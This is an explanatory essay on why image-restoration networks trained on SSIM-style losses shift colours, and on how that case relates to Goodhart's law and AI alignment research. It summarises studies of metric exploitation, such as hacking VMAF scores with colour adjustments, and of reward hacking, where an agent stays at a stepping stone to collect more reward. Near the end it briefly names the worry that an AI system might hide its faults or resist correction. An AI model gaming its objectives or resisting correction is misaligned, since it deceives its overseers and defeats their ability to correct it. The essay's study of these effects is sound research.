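$$\hat z^{\,c}=\frac{z^c-\mu_z^c}{\sigma_z^c}\,\sigma_x^c+\mu_x^c$$

Matching the output's colour statistics to the input's takes no training and removes a bias that is the same everywhere, but it can't correct one that affects only part of the picture. Suppose the upper half is sky with blue 20 levels too low, and the lower half is a correctly restored wall. The average blue is 10 levels too low, so matching the means adds 10 everywhere, which leaves the sky's blue 10 levels too low and makes the wall's 10 levels too high. Matching the standard deviations can also exaggerate contrast when the input is noisy. If the true standard deviation is 40 and the noise has a standard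 deviation of 30, the input's total is 50, and the correction stretches the contrast of a perfect output by a quarter.

*Label-guided Facial Retouching Reversion* (2024) found that a correction over the whole image failed to restore the colour of an earring, so it matches the statistics of corresponding patches at several sizes. *Exploiting Diffusion Prior for Real-World Image Super-Resolution* (2023) splits the generated image and the input into a blurred layer and a layer of fine detail, then combines the generated image's detail with the input's blurred layer. This gives each region its own correction, but it assumes that colour varies slowly across an image and that most damage is fine-grained. The paper still uses the simpler matching of means and standard deviations by default.

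The benefit depends on how far the colours have shifted. In *3DEnhancer* (2024), which improves pictures of an object from several viewpoints, replacing the blurred layer improved PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS for a baseline model, but made little difference to the paper's own model, whose training included images with deliberate local colour changes. *Spatial Degradation-Aware and Temporal Consistent Diffusion Model for Compressed Video Super-Resolution* (2025) matches the colours and lighting of its output to those of the compressed frames.

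These corrections don't depend on diffusion, so they could also be applied to a network trained on MS-SSIM for super-resolution or mild JPEG repair. They are no use for brightening dark photographs or removing haze, because the input's brightness and colours are part of the damage in those tasks.

### What current papers combine

Recent restoration papers often train on several of these losses at once. The table gives the weights in three recipes.

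| Loss term | Afifi and colleagues (camera pipeline) | Lu and Miaou (low light) | *Beyond Uniform Restoration* (several kinds of damage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 2.5, on RGB | 0.5, on a and b only | 1 |
| SSIM | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| VGG features | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Colour | 1.0 on chroma, 0.02 on ΔE76 | 2.0 on colour histograms | none |
| Other | terms for separate stages | none | 1, on an estimated map of the damage |

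The weights are hard to compare directly because the terms have different ranges. For example, ΔE76 can exceed 100, while ℓ1 on RGB never exceeds 1.

All three recipes combine ℓ1, SSIM and VGG features. *IAML* and *PaaF* are also from 2026; *IAML* pairs SSIM with MSE, and *PaaF* pairs it with ℓ1. None of these five papers relies on a structural loss alone, though five papers are too few to establish what is most common across the field. The two papers whose main subject includes colour use an explicit colour term.

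In the recipes that include ℓ1 on RGB, the ℓ1 term does far more than SSIM to correct a small bias in a bright channel. For a 2-level error in the blue sky, its slope is about 100 times that of SSIM's luminance term with the equal weights used in *Beyond Uniform Restoration*, and about 500 times with the weights used by Afifi and colleagues. *Beyond Uniform Restoration* reports only PSNR and SSIM. Afifi and colleagues, and Lu and Miaou, also report a colour difference, so readers can check the colours separately.

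## What the case shows about measurable objectives and intended goals

Someone has to notice that good scores can come with wrong colours before they can fix the problem by adding a colour term to the loss. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. The popular version is that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people make it a target. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, have developed more exact versions. Their work concerns public policy, simulated agents and future AI systems, so applying it to a dull sky in a restored image takes some interpretation.

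### Four ways for a measure to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In the paper's basic setting, a decision-maker who cannot observe the goal $G$ keeps only the options whose measured value $M$ reaches some threshold. The paper describes four mechanisms, called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial, and says they often occur together.

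A regressional effect needs only random error. Suppose $M$ is $G$ plus noise, and $G$ and the noise follow bell curves of equal width around zero. An option with a measured value of 10 then has an expected true value of 5, because noise accounts for the rest. Selecting for $M$ still improves $G$ on average, so the result is disappointing but not harmful. Something similar happens when a researcher trains many restoration networks and publishes the one with the highest MS-SSIM. Random error does not explain the colour shifts, because it would have no consistent direction, while the shifts usually go towards duller colours and are worst in bright, flat areas.

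Random error in a measure does more damage when very large errors are much more common than very good results. According to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, high scores can then come almost entirely from error, so strong selection for them serves the true goal no better than no selection. This cannot happen at SSIM's maximum score of 1, because only the reference image reaches it.

In an extremal effect, optimisation moves into a region where the earlier relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. One version, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency, is like fitting a straight line to a short piece of a curve and extending it too far. SSIM's reputation comes from its results on compressed photographs with only minor colour errors. A network trained on SSIM can produce images unlike those photographs, with clean texture but shifted colour.

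This fits the colour error well, except for the word "extremal". SSIM is exactly right at its maximum, and the dull colours appeared at scores that were not extreme, since the ℓ1 networks in Zhao and colleagues' experiments scored higher on MS-SSIM. The error arose because the images were of an unfamiliar kind.

Causal effects arise when someone intervenes on a system and changes the relationship that made the proxy useful. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of two school tests with correlated results. If a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills, marks may rise on both tests, but the correlation between them is likely to fall. In photographs, stronger compression does more damage to both texture and colour, so a texture score also carries some information about colour. Training a network to restore texture breaks that link, because texture can then improve without any improvement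 in colour. Venkataramanan and colleagues' negative weight for chroma probably relied on the same link.

An adversarial effect requires another party with its own goals. In the standard example, a possibly untrue story from colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect the reward. A restoration network has no goals that could conflict with its engineer's, but people who enter software in a public ranking have goals that could conflict with the organisers'.

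### Is colour missing or only underweighted?

A proxy may also fail because it leaves out part of what people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a person and a robot. The state of the world has $L$ attributes, and the person's utility $U$ rises with each of them. A constraint, such as limited time or space, prevents all of them from rising at once. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The robot optimises a proxy that rises with $J$ of the attributes, where $J<L$, and continues until it can raise the proxy no further.

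The paper's first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. The proof is that otherwise the robot could lower a missing attribute, use the freed resources to raise one in the proxy, and get a higher score.

Their example is a system that recommends content. It has four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being), and utility is their sum. No attribute can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, so utility is 16. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, optimisation can first bring all four attributes to 5, where utility peaks at 20. It then continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. Utility has then fallen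 to 14.1, lower than at the start, although the proxy rose throughout.

A second theorem gives two conditions under which the damage has no limit. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must either be impossible or push the person's utility below any given level. Second, at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall low enough. Fully optimising any incomplete proxy then leaves the person's utility below any chosen level.

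Colour is an attribute missing from the objective if a network with three output channels trains on a luma score alone. Even then, the theorem's prediction of the worst possible colour would follow only if making the colour worse freed capacity that could improve the luma. That might happen in a network with a limited number of weights, since the weights no longer have to reproduce chroma, but there is no reason to expect the colours to be as wrong as possible.

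When SSIM and MS-SSIM are averaged over red, green and blue, every colour error lowers the score a little, so colour is underweighted rather than left out, and the theorem does not apply. How much difference this makes depends on how scarce the network's resources are. Suppose texture quality $t$ and colour quality $c$ compete under the limit $t^2+c^2\le100$, and the proxy is $t+wc$. Maximising the proxy with equal weights ($w=1$) brings both to about 7.1. With $w=0.01$, texture reaches almost 10 and colour about 0.1, which is nearly the same as leaving colour out.

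The colour and texture of a photograph can't be better than correct. Once a network has got the texture as right as it can, it can still improve its score by correcting the colours, even if the objective gives colour only a tiny weight. Larger networks and longer training should therefore reduce colour errors caused by giving colour too little weight, but would not reliably reduce those caused by leaving it out of the objective. This may be part of why recent networks seem to shift colours less.

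A small weighting error can do more damage than a large one. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy gives a small reward for reaching a stepping stone on the way to the real goal. The reward for the real goal is far larger, but after reaching it the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can get another reward. Staying at the stepping stone forever gives a higher average reward, so the slight misweighting means that the agent never pursues the goal. SSIM's weighting of colour against noise in a bright, flat sky is far more lopsided, yet it usually only makes the colours somewhat dull.

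Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes to their model prevent the loss. One is to forbid the robot from altering the attributes missing from its proxy, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. Transferring the colours of the damaged input to a restored image works in a similar way, and both methods help only if the starting values are worth keeping. The researchers add that it is hard to protect a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

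The other change is to let the person inspect the state regularly and replace the proxy. To choose the new proxy, the person uses each attribute's sensitivity, which is the gain in utility from raising it divided by the resources this consumes:

$$\text{sensitivity}_i=\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the attribute and $C$ measures the use of resources. If the proxy always contains the most sensitive attributes, every short stretch of optimisation raises utility, as long as the robot wastes no resources and doesn't move too fast between inspections. Zhao and colleagues did roughly one round of this by hand when they saw the dull colours and added ℓ1 to the loss.

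### Neglect and exploitation

A proxy can spoil a feature of an image in two ways that call for different remedies. In neglect, the feature drifts because errors in it are cheap. In exploitation, optimisation changes the feature because the change raises the score. The two differ in how the score $S$ responds to an error of size $b$ when the rest of the image stays the same:

$$\text{neglect: } \frac{\partial S}{\partial b}\ \text{slightly below 0},\qquad \text{exploitation: } \frac{\partial S}{\partial b}>0$$

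Training with SSIM can shift colours because a colour error lowers the score only slightly wherever the texture correlates positively with the original. This weak penalty alone does not explain why the colours usually become duller rather than more vivid. A network with a weak colour signal may settle on colours that suit many training photographs at once, and such an average would be greyer. No experiment has tested this explanation.

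Much writing on alignment is about exploitation. The Arbital article *Goodhart's Curse* warns that a powerful agent optimising a proxy will in effect seek out the places where the proxy overstates the true value. More optimisation makes exploitation worse, whereas it may help when the problem is neglect.

VMAF, a video quality score developed by Netflix with the University of Southern California, can also be exploited by changing colour and contrast. It combines several simpler measures using a model fitted to viewers' ratings and, like SSIM, compares a video with its reference. In *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion*, Zvezdakova, Zvezdakov and colleagues (2019) applied common colour and contrast adjustments to four videos before compressing them. In one case VMAF rose from 68 to 74, while SSIM fell only from 0.88 to 0.86. Software developers could use such adjustments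 to cheat in comparisons of video compression, which makes this an adversarial effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense.

The 2019 experiment did not test viewers' opinions, though the researchers thought that several of the altered frames looked almost the same as the originals. In *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG*, Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues (2021) followed it with a much larger test on 618 videos. They searched automatically for adjustments that raised VMAF, and the most effective method raised it by a median of 50.2 per cent and a maximum of 218.8 per cent. Netflix had by then released VMAF NEG, a version designed not to reward such enhancement. It was more resistant, but adjustments still raised its scores by 5.9 per cent on average and by up to 23.6 per cent.

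Siniukov and colleagues also asked 114 people to compare versions of six videos in pairs. Viewers preferred the original in 58.3 per cent of direct comparisons, not far above chance, although the altered videos had VMAF scores 46 per cent higher on average. Most of the adjustments left the visual quality the same or made it worse, but one altered version ranked above the original. The researchers attribute this to people choosing the more beautiful picture, and recommend also checking how closely a video matches its reference. Some of the increase in VMAF may therefore reflect a real gain in appeal, but not in fidelity.

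VMAF could be exploited because an altered copy could score higher than the reference itself. No altered copy can do so on SSIM, but SSIM is still a poor check against the exploitation of VMAF. The Graphics & Media Lab Video Group's *Ways of cheating on popular objective metrics*, from the same university laboratory as the VMAF experiments, notes that SSIM is almost insensitive to changes in brightness, contrast, hue and saturation. A nearly constant SSIM is therefore weak evidence that the adjustments did no harm. Optimising a combination of VMAF and SSIM could have the same weakness, since a change can raise VMAF while hardly affecting SSIM.

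### When further optimisation does harm

In a popular picture of Goodhart's law, performance on the true goal improves at first and then gets worse as optimisation continues. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this happens. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible. The researchers used small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, in which they could specify both a true reward and an imperfect proxy. They optimised the proxy with increasing strength and recorded the true reward at each stage.

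The true reward dropped from an earlier peak in 19.3 per cent of about 30,000 experiments. Drops were less likely when the proxy was closer to the true reward. The percentage depends on how the researchers generated their worlds and rewards, so it is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail, but it shows that a drop is neither rare nor inevitable.

Their explanation is geometric. A policy corresponds to a point that records how often the agent takes each action in each situation, and the possible points form a solid with flat faces. Rewards correspond to directions, and the angle between two directions measures how far the rewards disagree. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees, moving in the direction of the proxy at first raises the true reward too. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and continue along it, which may lower the true reward.

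Optimising a proxy can first raise the intended goal and then lower it. Suppose the proxy is $x+y$ and the goal is $2x-\tfrac12y$, with $x$ at most 1 and $y$ at most 3. Starting from zero, steepest ascent on the proxy raises $x$ and $y$ equally until they reach (1, 1), where the proxy is 2 and the goal is 1.5. Only $y$ can still grow, so optimisation then raises it to 3. This doubles the proxy to 4 but reduces the goal to 0.5.

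Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping training before the goal gets worse. The rule requires an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy and the goal. Training stops when the gain in the proxy per unit of distance travelled falls below $\sin\theta$ times the steepest possible gain. In the example, the angle is about 59 degrees and the steepest gain is 1.41, so the threshold is 1.21. The gain along the edge is only 1, so training stops at (1, 1), where the goal is still at its peak.

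The rule prevented every drop in their experiments, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the world. It stops as soon as any goal within the permitted angle might suffer, even if the actual goal would have kept improving. It also gives no guarantee if $\theta$ is too small. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, but *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance for general-purpose AI. It concludes that such systems need a limit on optimisation as a matter of principle. The two positions are compatible, because the stopping rule works only for people who already know roughly how wrong their proxy is.

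No comparable curve exists for image restoration. Zhao and colleagues report scores only for finished networks, and their MS-SSIM networks were, if anything, probably under-optimised. Ding and colleagues' search on single images led back to the reference, the opposite of a Goodhart drop. However, a network with limited capacity may reach a point where it can improve texture only by making colour worse, and that limit would act like the edge in the example.

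To look for such a point, researchers could train one network design on MS-SSIM alone, using exactly the formula that later scores it, and save copies throughout training. Several runs from different starting weights would show how much of any drop is due to chance. They would measure progress on the proxy by MS-SSIM on new photographs, because the score on the training photographs could also rise through memorisation. To measure progress on the goal, viewers would see each output in colour beside its reference and rate colour and texture separately. Researchers could use a colour-difference formula for the copies that viewers had no time to judge.

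If viewers' overall ratings rose and then fell while MS-SSIM kept rising, that would be a Goodhart drop. Colour ratings that still improved, but more slowly than texture ratings, would suggest neglect of colour. Repeating the runs with networks of different sizes would help show whether limited capacity is responsible, and training a network on ℓ1 would show how much colour error comes from the task itself.

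### Where the analogy stops

*Steganography and the CycleGAN*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, presents an image network as a case study in alignment failure. The colour error is a more limited case.

A restoration network turns one set of pixel values into another. It does not plan or choose a series of actions, so it cannot influence how people will judge or retrain it. The dull sky is evidence about how training distributes errors, but not about whether an AI system would hide its faults or resist correction, which are among the more serious worries in alignment.

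Anyone who compares the output with the original can see that the blue has faded, and an engineer can quickly change the loss. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation example, by contrast, the designers can count clicks immediately, but community well-being is extremely hard to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of inspecting the state and updating the proxy depends on a person being able to see what has gone wrong.

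In image restoration, a reference image gives the correct colour of every pixel throughout training, and existing pixel losses would have measured the colour error. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that designers should regard misspecified rewards as a fundamental problem and not merely as bad engineering, much as economists accept that no contract can cover every eventuality. The colour error is closer to bad engineering, because researchers applied a greyscale formula to colour and could largely repair the result with one extra term. Many goals given to AI systems, such as useful advice or a fair decision, have no reference to compare the output with, so the same repair is not available.

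The colour case only partly supports the argument that if proxies fail even under these easy conditions, they must fail badly under harder ones. Some researchers still score colour networks on luma in 2026, although luma scores are well known to miss colour errors and scoring all three channels takes almost no extra work. This suggests that people do not always fix a proxy even when they can. But a dull sky in a benchmark harms nobody, and engineers might check more carefully where the stakes were higher.
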